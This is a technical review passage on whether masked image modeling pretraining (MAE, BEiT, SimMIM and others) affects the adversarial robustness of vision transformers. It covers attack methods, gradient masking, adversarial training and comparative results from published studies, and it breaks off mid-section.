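# Masked image modeling pretraining and the adversarial robustness of vision transformers

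## Masked image modeling, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Masked image modeling (MIM) trains an image network without labels by hiding part of each image and teaching the network to predict it from the visible part. This stage is called pretraining. Engineers then fine-tune the pretrained weights on labeled images for another task, usually classification. Most of these networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of small squares.

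Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify an image correctly after someone has deliberately altered it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice and still fool an ordinary classifier with high probability. Researchers developed masked image modeling (MIM) to get better accuracy from unlabeled images. Whether it also helps against deliberate attacks is a separate question, and posing it properly requires concepts from both fields.

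### Patches and masks

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the ViT by changing as little as possible in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes a sequence as input, so they cut the image into square patches and arranged them in a sequence. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, yields N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image cut into 16 by 16 patches yields a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches.

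Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colors). A learned linear map turns them into a vector, and the model adds a position embedding, a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, a self-attention step lets every patch use information from every other patch, and a small network then transforms each patch's vector separately. The model processes an extra "class token" along with the patches, and a final layer turns that token's final vector into a label. ViT-S, with about 22 million parameters, and ViT-B, with about 87 million, recur in the robustness experiments.

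*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known MIM method, the masked autoencoder (MAE). MAE removes a random 75% of the patches in each training image, 147 of the 196, and the encoder, an ordinary ViT, processes only the remaining 49. A much smaller transformer, the decoder, then receives the 49 encoded patches and 147 copies of a "mask token", a single learned vector that stands for a removed patch. Position embeddings mark where each removed patch belongs. The decoder outputs pixel values, and the loss is the mean squared error between these and the original pixels, computed only on the removed patches. After pretraining, MAE discards the decoder and fine-tunes the encoder on all 196 patches of each image.

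The masking ratio is high because neighboring patches of a photograph look so alike that a network could fill small holes by extending the surrounding lines and textures, learning little about objects. Hiding three quarters of the picture makes that strategy ineffective. BERT, the language model that popularized this kind of training, typically hides 15% of its input. Keeping mask tokens out of the encoder also reduces computation and improves accuracy. When He and colleagues included them, pretraining took 3.3 times the computation, and the accuracy of ViT-L, a model of about 300 million parameters, fell from 84.9% to 84.2% after fine-tuning. The same model trained from random weights reached 82.5%. These accuracies are for ImageNet-1K ("ImageNet" from here on), a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes.

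### One objective, three versions

MIM methods share a single training objective. In a form close to the one that Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) use in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,M}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ell\big(\hat y_i,\,y_i\big)\right],\qquad \hat y = h\big(E(\tilde x)\big).$$

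Here M is the random set of hidden patches and x̃ is the image with those patches missing. E is the encoder, h is the prediction head (in MAE, the decoder), and θ is the weights of both. The target for hidden patch i is y_i, and ℓ is the penalty for predicting it wrongly. The methods differ in y, ℓ and h, and in the encoder's input.

| Method | Hidden share | Encoder input | Head | Target and penalty |
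|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 75%, single patches at random | visible patches only | small transformer | pixels, squared error |
| BEiT | about 40%, in blocks | visible patches and mask tokens | softmax classifier | one of 8,192 codes, negative log-likelihood |
| SimMIM | 60% by default, random 32 × 32 squares | visible patches and mask tokens | one linear layer | pixels, absolute error |

BEiT came first. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, worried that a network asked for raw pixels would spend its capacity on short-range dependencies and fine detail. They therefore borrowed a tokenizer, a separately trained network that turns an image into a 14 by 14 grid of discrete codes from a vocabulary of 8,192. Each patch thus has a code, much as each position in a sentence has a word. BEiT hides up to 75 patches in contiguous blocks, puts mask tokens in their place, and learns to name the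 missing codes. With z_i for the correct code, the penalty is

$$\ell = -\log p(z_i \mid \tilde x).$$

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, simplified the method instead. Their model predicts pixels, as MAE does, but the mask tokens pass through the encoder and the head is a single linear layer. Heavier heads did no better in their tests (82.8% ImageNet accuracy for the linear layer, 82.4% and 82.5% for the two largest alternatives). The survey *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (2024) suggests that a linear head is enough because SimMIM's mask tokens already exchange information with the visible patches inside the encoder. In MAE, that exchange can only happen in the decoder, which must therefore be a transformer.

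The inventors disagree on whether predicting codes works better than predicting pixels. Bao and colleagues found pixel prediction clearly worse in their own ablation. With MAE's design, He and colleagues measured 85.3% for codes and 85.4% for pixels normalized within each patch, a negligible difference, and Xie and colleagues also found pixels no worse. These results all concern clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Huang and colleagues later linked the choice of target to robustness.

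The rival starting points are supervised and contrastive pretraining. Supervised pretraining is ordinary classification: the network learns to predict human labels on a large dataset, and engineers then replace its last layer to suit the new task. Contrastive pretraining needs no labels. In MoCo v3, the version that Chen, Xie and He (2021) describe in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the training procedure takes two random crops of one image, distorts each at random, and encodes one as a vector q and the other as k⁺. Crops of other images give vectors k⁻. The loss is

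$$\ell_{\text{con}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k^-}e^{\,(q\cdot k^-\,-\,q\cdot k^+)/\tau}\Big),$$

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar vectors. The loss falls when the two views of one image get similar vectors and views of different images get dissimilar ones. The network therefore learns features that survive cropping and distortion, and nothing obliges it to reconstruct anything. Contrastive methods depend heavily on those random distortions. MAE works with almost none.

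### What the attacker may do

An attack needs rules, or the attacker could simply swap the picture for another. The usual rule is the l-infinity threat model. The attacker may add any perturbation δ to the image as long as no single pixel value changes by more than a budget ε:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon.$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each color, and researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. At 4/255, the usual budget on ImageNet, a red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. At 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10 (a set of 32 by 32 thumbnails in ten classes), it can become anything from 112 to 128. These shifts are only about 1.6% and 3.1% of the full range, but the attacker may change every value at once, including all 150,528 in a 224 by 224 image, and shift each in whichever direction does the most damage.

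Some papers use other budgets. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used 2/255 on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues used budgets as low as 0.5/255 for models without adversarial training. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, cannot be interpreted without knowing the budget and the attack.

To find a damaging δ, the attacker normally uses the model's own gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. This presumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the weights. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,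 the update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss L at the current image, keeps only the sign for each pixel value, and moves each value by the step size α. The projection Π then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε, so the result stays inside the permitted set 𝒮. Attackers often start from a random point in 𝒮 and repeat the attack from several such points.

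To test how much a run of PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from each dataset they studied. The runs ended at different points, but with very similar loss values and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### When the gradients mislead

PGD can nonetheless fail badly, and then the model looks safer than it is. Gradient masking is the name for the case where a network's gradients are of no use for finding adversarial examples although the examples exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an instance that needs nothing exotic. Let z_i be a classifier's raw score for class i, p_i the probability it assigns to that class, and y the correct class. The gradient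 of the standard cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the classifier is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other p_i is almost 0, which makes each term so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defense whose gradients were zero almost everywhere and divided its scores by constants of up to 1,000. PGD began to work, and the defense's apparent robustness dropped.

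*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes other causes of obfuscated gradients, including operations that have no usable gradient, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of nine defenses from one 2018 conference relied on such effects, and attacks built to get around them succeeded.

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's answer, and it has become the standard test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

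- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They propose it as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

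Gradient masking also has symptoms that are easy to check for, several of which appear in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021). Gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones, attacks should do more damage with more steps or a larger budget, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. A model that violates one of these expectations is probably masking its gradients. Masking also comes in degrees, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) measures it rather than treating it as a yes-or-no property.

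### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the most dependable defense known from this literature. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the procedure runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used this procedure to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks.

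Adversarial training with an N-step attack is roughly N times slower than standard training. Wong and colleagues reported that earlier PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 80 hours. They reached about the same robustness, 45% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255, in six minutes by replacing PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point and adding some general speed-ups.

Single-step adversarial training can suffer from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness builds up for a while and then collapses, often within a single epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a collapse in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only single-step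 accuracy would have thought training was going well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse by a loss of local linearity. One large step finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays roughly constant across the permitted region. They measured this as the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point, and it dropped sharply at the collapse. The network had become so curved around each image that the single step produced a harmless perturbation, while PGD, which takes many small steps and corrects its direction at each one, still found harmful ones. The training itself had produced gradient masking. Starting from a random point prevents this only for small enough perturbations. In their tests with the recommended step size, the network remained robust at 9/255 but had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

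### Why vision transformers find this hard

A convolutional network computes each feature from a small window of adjacent pixels, and the window widens gradually from layer to layer. Its architecture has a built-in assumption of locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes as the idea that nearby pixels are more related than distant ones. A ViT's architecture assumes very little locality. It uses the image's two-dimensional layout once, to cut the image into patches, and self-attention then connects all patches alike. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position embeddings initially contain no information about which patches are neighbors, so the model must learn every spatial relation from data. Their ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization,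 but matched or outperformed them when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

Adversarial training from random weights aggravates the problem. The network has to classify correctly throughout a region around each image, which according to Mądry and colleagues takes considerably more capacity than classifying the image alone. Each pass over the data also takes several times more computation, which makes long training, the obvious remedy for a data-hungry model, less practical. Heavy augmentation (random distortion and blending of the training images) is another common remedy, but *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which it often degraded adversarial training of ViTs, and a proposal to phase it in gradually.

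The lack of a built-in locality bias is a plausible explanation for why ViTs are difficult to train adversarially, but it has not been demonstrated, since the evidence comes largely from ordinary training. It does explain the appeal of pretraining, because a ViT that has already learned from unlabeled images how patches relate to each other can start the compute-intensive adversarial training stage with that knowledge.

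### What a robustness figure measures

A pretrained encoder does not output classes, so researchers have to turn it into a classifier before they can measure its robust accuracy. How they do this determines which question they are answering.

Some studies fine-tune a model on unaltered images and then attack it. Huang and colleagues compare pretraining methods this way, using the same architecture and fine-tuning for each. Because training includes no adversarial perturbations, the comparison isolates any robustness that comes from pretraining.

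Other researchers use the pretrained weights as the starting point for adversarial training with labels, called adversarial fine-tuning, to test whether they lead to a more robust classifier than supervised, contrastive or random weights do. Poor robustness after ordinary fine-tuning does not rule this out, because adversarial fine-tuning may replace the fragile features while keeping what the network has learned about the layout of images. Adversarial pretraining introduces perturbations earlier. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) distinguishes it from adversarial training by the absence of labels.

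A test-time defense does not change training but adds a step when the model is used, such as altering or repairing each image before classification. The reported robustness figure then describes the model and the added step together. Gradient masking is a particular danger because the added step may be random or may block gradients. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense and targets the whole system. Perturbations computed against the classifier alone can show only that the defense stops an attacker who does not know about it.

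## Five pretraining methods compared after ordinary fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of pretraining methods under attack, without adversarial training at any stage. They compared five ViT-B/16 models, each pretrained differently: supervised, contrastive (MoCo v3), and three kinds of MIM (BEiT, PeCo and MAE). Like BEiT, PeCo predicts codes, but its tokenizer was trained with a perceptual loss. This loss compares two images using features computed by another network, so the codes should reflect what a patch depicts more than its exact pixels.

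The masked models all had 800 epochs of pretraining under the same recipe. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on unaltered ImageNet images for 100 epochs. They attacked the resulting classifiers with 20-step PGD, AutoAttack, a momentum attack, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the answer. They also ran the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, and its results were always within 0.3 points of PGD's.

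The budgets were 0.5/255 and 1/255, an eighth and a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The smaller one is half a brightness level, which an ordinary image file cannot store because it holds only whole numbers. The figures below are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | Momentum, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Momentum, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | C&W |
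|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 36.6 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 0.4 | 25.2 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 24.0 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

MAE has the second-best clean accuracy and is last, or tied for last, under every attack.

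### How much the ranking can bear

Under AutoAttack at 1/255, no model's accuracy exceeds 0.4%. Each model misclassifies at least 996 of every 1,000 test images, either without any attack or after a shift of at most one brightness level per pixel value. None of these models is robust in a way that would matter in deployment. The PGD columns rank them by how often a limited attack fails to find a perturbation that does exist. PeCo, for example, scores 13.1% under PGD and 0.1% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

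The ranking depends on the attack, so the order of the top four may not mean much. At 0.5/255, PeCo is 6.2 points ahead of BEiT under PGD but 0.6 points behind it under AutoAttack. The supervised model trails PeCo by five points under PGD but leads it by about two under AutoAttack. MoCo v3 comes first in most columns, but PeCo overtakes it under PGD at 1/255.

MAE's last place is better supported. The best evidence is the AutoAttack column at 0.5/255, because the attack is strong and the perturbation budget is small enough for the models to differ. MAE scores 1.6% there, and the others score between 3.9% and 7.8%.

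Huang and colleagues also ran attacks under an l2 limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared pixel changes instead of the change to each pixel value. Under PGD with the smaller of two l2 budgets, MAE's accuracy is nearly the same as the supervised model's, 58.4% to 58.7%. Under AutoAttack, MAE falls to 5.9%, compared with 13.7% for the supervised model and 15.9% to 20.9% for the rest. The PGD attack was probably too weak to separate MAE from the supervised model. Its budget works out at about 0.39 and AutoAttack's was 0.2, so if both use the same pixel scale, AutoAttack reduced accuracy far more with about half the budget.

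### Pixel targets and fine detail

Huang and colleagues blame MAE's reconstruction target, in an argument based on spatial frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and the high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. Raw pixels contain all of these, so a network that must predict them uses capacity on fine detail, as Bao and colleagues had feared when they chose codes for BEiT. Perturbations from ordinary attacks on natural images lie mostly in the medium and high frequencies, although this varies with the dataset, so a model that depends on those frequencies should be easier to fool.

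MAE's normalization of its pixel targets fits this account. It removes each patch's average brightness, the lowest-frequency part of the patch, and leaves only the variation within the patch.

Huang and colleagues' first piece of evidence is a filtering test. They transformed random ImageNet validation images into the frequency domain, kept only the frequencies within a given radius of the lowest one, and transformed the images back. Across a range of radii, MAE was less accurate on the filtered images than the supervised model and the other masked models. For the second piece of evidence, they used a related transform, the discrete cosine transform, to compute how strongly the classification loss responds to each frequency. The resulting maps show that MAE responds more to medium and high frequencies than the other models do.

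Both tests support the claim that the fine-tuned MAE classifier uses fine detail more than the other classifiers do, but they cannot show that the pixel target caused this or that the reliance on detail makes the model fragile.

The third piece of evidence is weaker. Huang and colleagues compared the features of clean and attacked images layer by layer and found that the three masked models behaved alike until the last three layers, where the attack changed MAE's features much more. But the attack also succeeds more often on MAE, and it can't change a model's answer without changing the features near the output, so some of this difference just reflects the higher success rate.

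MAE also treats the parts of an image more uniformly than the other models do. Perturbations computed against the supervised model and MoCo v3 visibly trace the main object, while those computed against MAE spread over the whole picture and vary least from pixel to pixel (a variance of 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.77 × 10⁻⁴ for the supervised model). These differences in variance do not correspond to robustness, since PeCo's perturbations have the second-lowest variance and PeCo has the highest PGD accuracy at 1/255.

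### Changing the target

A better test of the hypothesis is to change MAE's target and leave the rest alone. Huang and colleagues pretrained MAE again with an added perceptual loss. A small pretrained transformer, ViT-Tiny, processes both the original image x and the reconstruction x̂, and the loss compares its normalized features f_l at four depths:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{pix}}+\mu\sum_{l\in\{3,6,9,12\}}\big\|f_l(x)-f_l(\hat x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \mu=1.$$

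Here L_pix is MAE's usual pixel error. After ordinary fine-tuning, PGD accuracy at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, C&W accuracy from 5.9% to 14.6%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 0.0% to 2.3%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 83.6% to 83.9%. The AutoAttack accuracy is still very low, but none of the five original models reached it at that budget. Huang and colleagues' attempt at adversarial pretraining raised PGD accuracy by nearly as much but left AutoAttack accuracy at 0.0%.

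The gains also appeared on two smaller datasets at 4/255, but less evenly. On DTD, a collection of textures, PGD accuracy rose from 39.4% to 42.6% and AutoAttack accuracy from 5.2% to 11.2%. On CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, PGD accuracy rose from 17.8% to 19.0% and AutoAttack accuracy from 0.2% to 3.9%.

The pixel loss kept its full weight throughout, so predicting pixels does not by itself limit a model to MAE's original score. Adding a target that depends on content raised MAE's accuracy under PGD to the level of the supervised model. This result is the strongest support for the view that the target matters. Accuracy under attack cannot show whether the target matters because it shifts the model away from high frequencies.

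### Other differences between the models

BEiT and MAE differ in much more than their targets, including the share of patches they hide and how they handle mask tokens. BEiT also takes its tokenizer from DALL-E, an image generator, so its pretraining uses a second network already trained on images. For PeCo, the second network is its own tokenizer, and for the MAE with the perceptual loss, it is ViT-Tiny. Every masked model that beats plain MAE in this comparison used another trained network. The benefit could come from the kind of target or from what that network had learned.

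A better-controlled test would attack two MAE models, one trained to predict pixels and the other to predict codes, like the pair whose clean accuracy He and colleagues compared. Both models would use the same masking and encoder, though predicting codes would still require an outside tokenizer.

The fine-tuning recipe may also explain some of the gap, as Huang and colleagues note. Engineers usually fine-tune a ViT with layer-wise decay, which multiplies the learning rate by a fixed factor at each block further from the output. With a factor of 0.65, the block ten places below the top one learns at 1.3% of the top block's rate, and with a factor of 0.75, it learns at 5.6%. MAE often uses a larger factor than BEiT and PeCo, so its pretrained blocks change more during fine-tuning. The perceptual-loss experiment compares two versions of MAE under the same settings, so a recipe difference between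 MAE and BEiT is unlikely to explain the gain there.

Finally, the comparison uses only one checkpoint per method, so we don't know how much the results vary between random seeds. It would be surprising if seed variation explained a ten-point gap, like the one between MAE and BEiT under PGD at 0.5/255, but it could plausibly explain the gap of about one point between BEiT and the supervised model.

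MoCo v3 has no reconstruction target, so its good results need a separate explanation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results come from the strong image distortions used in contrastive training. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attribute them more to network design. They compared seven label-free methods, none of which reconstructs images, with a supervised baseline. Most of their models were ResNet-50s, a convolutional architecture, with all weights frozen except a final linear classifier. Averaged over their attacks, MoCo v3 kept 40.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the supervised model kept 34.5%.

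Earlier versions of MoCo lost more of their clean accuracy, 71% for the first and 52% for the second, compared with 46% for the third. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the first improvement to a projection head (a small network placed after the encoder during pretraining) and the second to an added prediction head and larger batches. But the second version also used stronger distortions, and they acknowledge that public checkpoints did not allow a controlled comparison.

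Their results also show that label-free pretraining does not always make a model more robust. SwAV, SimCLR and DINO, three of the seven methods, kept slightly less accuracy under attack than the supervised model did. The advantage of label-free pretraining narrowed considerably once the whole network was fine-tuned, and MoCo v3 did worse as a ViT than as a ResNet. These findings make it harder to attribute MoCo v3's modest lead in the ViT-B table to any single ingredient.

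### At the usual budget nothing is left

Differences between the pretraining methods appear only at very small perturbation budgets. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested ViT-B models after ordinary fine-tuning, using AutoAttack at 4/255 on a standard subset of 5,000 validation images. The MAE and SimMIM models had 800 epochs of pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
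|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 83.05 | 28.29 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| SimMIM | 83.62 | 30.38 | 1.13 | 0.00 |

The models still classify more than a quarter of the images correctly under the single-step attack, but only about 1% or less under ten smaller steps, and none under AutoAttack. Pretraining on noisy images instead of masked ones made little difference before any further defense was added, with the MAE version reaching 0.31% accuracy under PGD.

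SimMIM is useful here because it predicts pixels, like MAE, but passes mask tokens through the encoder, like BEiT. It was about as fragile as MAE, as the pixel-target hypothesis predicts. But You and colleagues had no BEiT model in the table, and BEiT would very likely have scored close to zero at 4/255 too, since its accuracy under AutoAttack was already 0.0% at 1/255.

Xu and colleagues found the same with a smaller model, and their experiment bears on whether fine-tuning destroys robustness gained in pretraining. They fine-tuned a MAE-pretrained ViT-S on natural images for either 5 or 50 epochs. On ImageNet, PGD accuracy was 0.02% after 5 epochs and 0.05% after 50. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.01% and 0.29%, with clean accuracy above 93% in both cases. The shorter fine-tuning gave no more protection, so long fine-tuning does not explain the lack of robustness. Xu and colleagues call the poor results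 expected because standard training on natural images produces features that predict the label well but break under attack, and the fine-tuning loss does not discourage such features.

### Blur and occlusion

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) give a very different impression of MAE in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned a ViT-B MAE and measured its accuracy on ten ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class, after blurring the images or covering parts of them. Across ten levels of Gaussian blur, accuracy fell only from 89.8% at the mildest to 80.8% at the strongest.

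The occlusion test was deliberately hard, covering the patches with the highest estimated contribution to the prediction first. These estimates came from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers. Accuracy stayed high with half of the patches covered and was still 60.8% with 90% covered.

The features were stable as well. Shrivastava and colleagues averaged each image's patch vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the clean and altered versions, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.79 over the ten blur levels, and to 0.67 at 90% occlusion. At the strongest blur, it averaged about 0.92 for images the model still classified correctly and about 0.29 for those it got wrong.

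Some of this stability is easy to understand, since MAE is pretrained on images with missing patches. Its encoder also uses distant patches from the first layer on, with average attention distances of roughly 80 to 120 pixels in every layer, whereas a standard ViT attends more locally in its early layers.

The blur result can be compatible with the filtering test of Huang and colleagues, even though blurring also removes high frequencies. Huang and colleagues found that MAE's performance drops more than other models' when fine detail is removed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a MAE model's performance drops fairly little in absolute terms, in a test with ten classes and blur kernels at most 11 pixels wide. The Shrivastava results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 common image corruptions, give some support to the frequency account. Accuracy stayed above 75% for many corruptions, including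 blur, weather and JPEG compression, but fell more steeply under noise, which adds high-frequency content.

None of these alterations is a worst-case perturbation, and the reason that stability against them says so little about attacks is mathematical. For a small change δ to an image x, the loss is roughly

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(x).$$

An attacker with budget ε sets each δ_j to ε times the sign of g_j. Every pixel change then raises the loss, and the total increase is ε times the sum of all |g_j|. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the loss is only ε times the square root of the sum of g_j². When the gradient is spread evenly over d pixel values, the attacker's increase is √d times the typical random change, or about 388 times for a 224 by 224 color image.

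Blur is not random, but it depends on the filter and the image, not on the model's gradient, so it can change an image a lot while doing little harm. The strongest blur in the study corresponds to a typical change of about 25 brightness levels per pixel value, and the model still classified four in five images correctly. In Huang and colleagues' test, PGD could change each value by at most one level, yet it reduced MAE's accuracy to 1.9%. Attention-guided occlusion uses information from inside the model, but only to choose which patches to cover, not to search for the most harmful pixel values.

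### Attacks on frozen encoders

Fine-tuning the whole network complicates every result above, because the attacked model is no longer the pretrained one. Attacks on frozen encoders avoid this problem. They also match how developers often work: they download a public encoder, freeze it and train a small head for their own task. Adversarial training is hardly practical in that setting. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that adversarially training an image encoder frozen inside a vision-language model would require retraining the entire system.

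Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked MAE and two related models, MSN and DINOv2. MSN trains a network to produce the same features for a masked image as for the full image, without reconstructing pixels. DINOv2 combines a masked-prediction objective with self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output. Each frozen encoder fed a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, and the attacks ran on Imagenette, a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes.

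Pulfer and colleagues used two kinds of attack. The ordinary kind raises the classifier's error. Their new kind ignores the classifier and changes only the encoder's features z, by minimizing

$$\cos\big(z(x+\delta)-\mu,\;z(x)-\mu\big),$$

where μ is the average feature vector over a set of training images. Both ran for 50 PGD steps and aimed at a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels per pixel value.

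The ordinary attack left MAE with 5.9% accuracy, MSN with 5.1% and DINOv2 with 4.4%. The feature attack left them with 6.2%, 9.9% and 0.2%, respectively. The pretrained features were easy to attack even without fine-tuning of the encoder. MAE is not the weakest of the three, which might count against the pixel-target hypothesis, but all the scores are close to zero and DINOv2 was pretrained on a different and larger set of images.

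The same work also compares ordinary image damage with deliberate attack, using one model and one task. A frozen DINOv2 ViT-S with a classification head scored 96.3% on clean images from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. It scored 94.5% after heavy blur, 95.8% after JPEG compression and 0.0% under attack. Pulfer and colleagues call resistance to ordinary damage robustness and resistance to attack security. Good corruption scores for newer encoders are evidence of robustness in this sense, not security. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, reports the best ImageNet-C result among the frozen encoders it compares, but this result doesn't show how those encoders behave under attack.

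Image forensics provides a partial exception. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked synthetic-image detectors built on frozen encoders, and against DINOv2 neither its own attack nor PGD exceeded a success rate of 0.62. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features. An attack success rate of 0.62 is still poor for a forensic tool, and a stronger attack could only raise it.

It is also unclear whether a bigger encoder helps. Pulfer and colleagues found that their feature attack worked better on smaller models. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which looked for defects in product images with a defense in place, found that the small DINOv2 outperformed the larger ones and that its lead grew under attack. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small input changes, but this cannot explain a difference between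 ViT-S and ViT-B, which both have 12 layers.

Full fine-tuning protects against an attacker who has only the public checkpoint, but not against one who has the fine-tuned weights. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public encoders and applied them to fine-tuned copies. Light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights, gave little protection. MAE kept 6.1% under the ordinary attack and 15.6% under the feature attack. After full fine-tuning, it kept 77.1% and 87.3%. When You and colleagues computed perturbations on a fully fine-tuned MAE itself, it kept 0% under AutoAttack.

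## Adversarial training started from MAE weights, supervised weights and random weights

After ordinary fine-tuning, the MAE and SimMIM classifiers had zero accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial training gives a ViT substantial accuracy at that perturbation size. To test whether masked pretraining provides good starting weights for adversarial training, researchers keep the training the same and change only those weights.

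### Random weights are a poor start

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained ViT-B adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, using a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. One run started from random weights and another from supervised ImageNet weights. The run from random weights underfitted, reaching only about 30% accuracy on attacked training images. Pretraining raised AutoAttack accuracy on the test images by about 16 points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, gave slightly lower robustness than pretraining on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million.

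This comparison mixes two benefits of pretraining, a better starting point and over a million additional training photographs. Mo and colleagues found a similar pattern on Imagenette. The overlap with the pretraining data is even closer there, because Imagenette's ten classes are ImageNet classes that the supervised weights had already been trained to recognize. They used an older version of Imagenette, though, to keep its test images out of the pretraining set.

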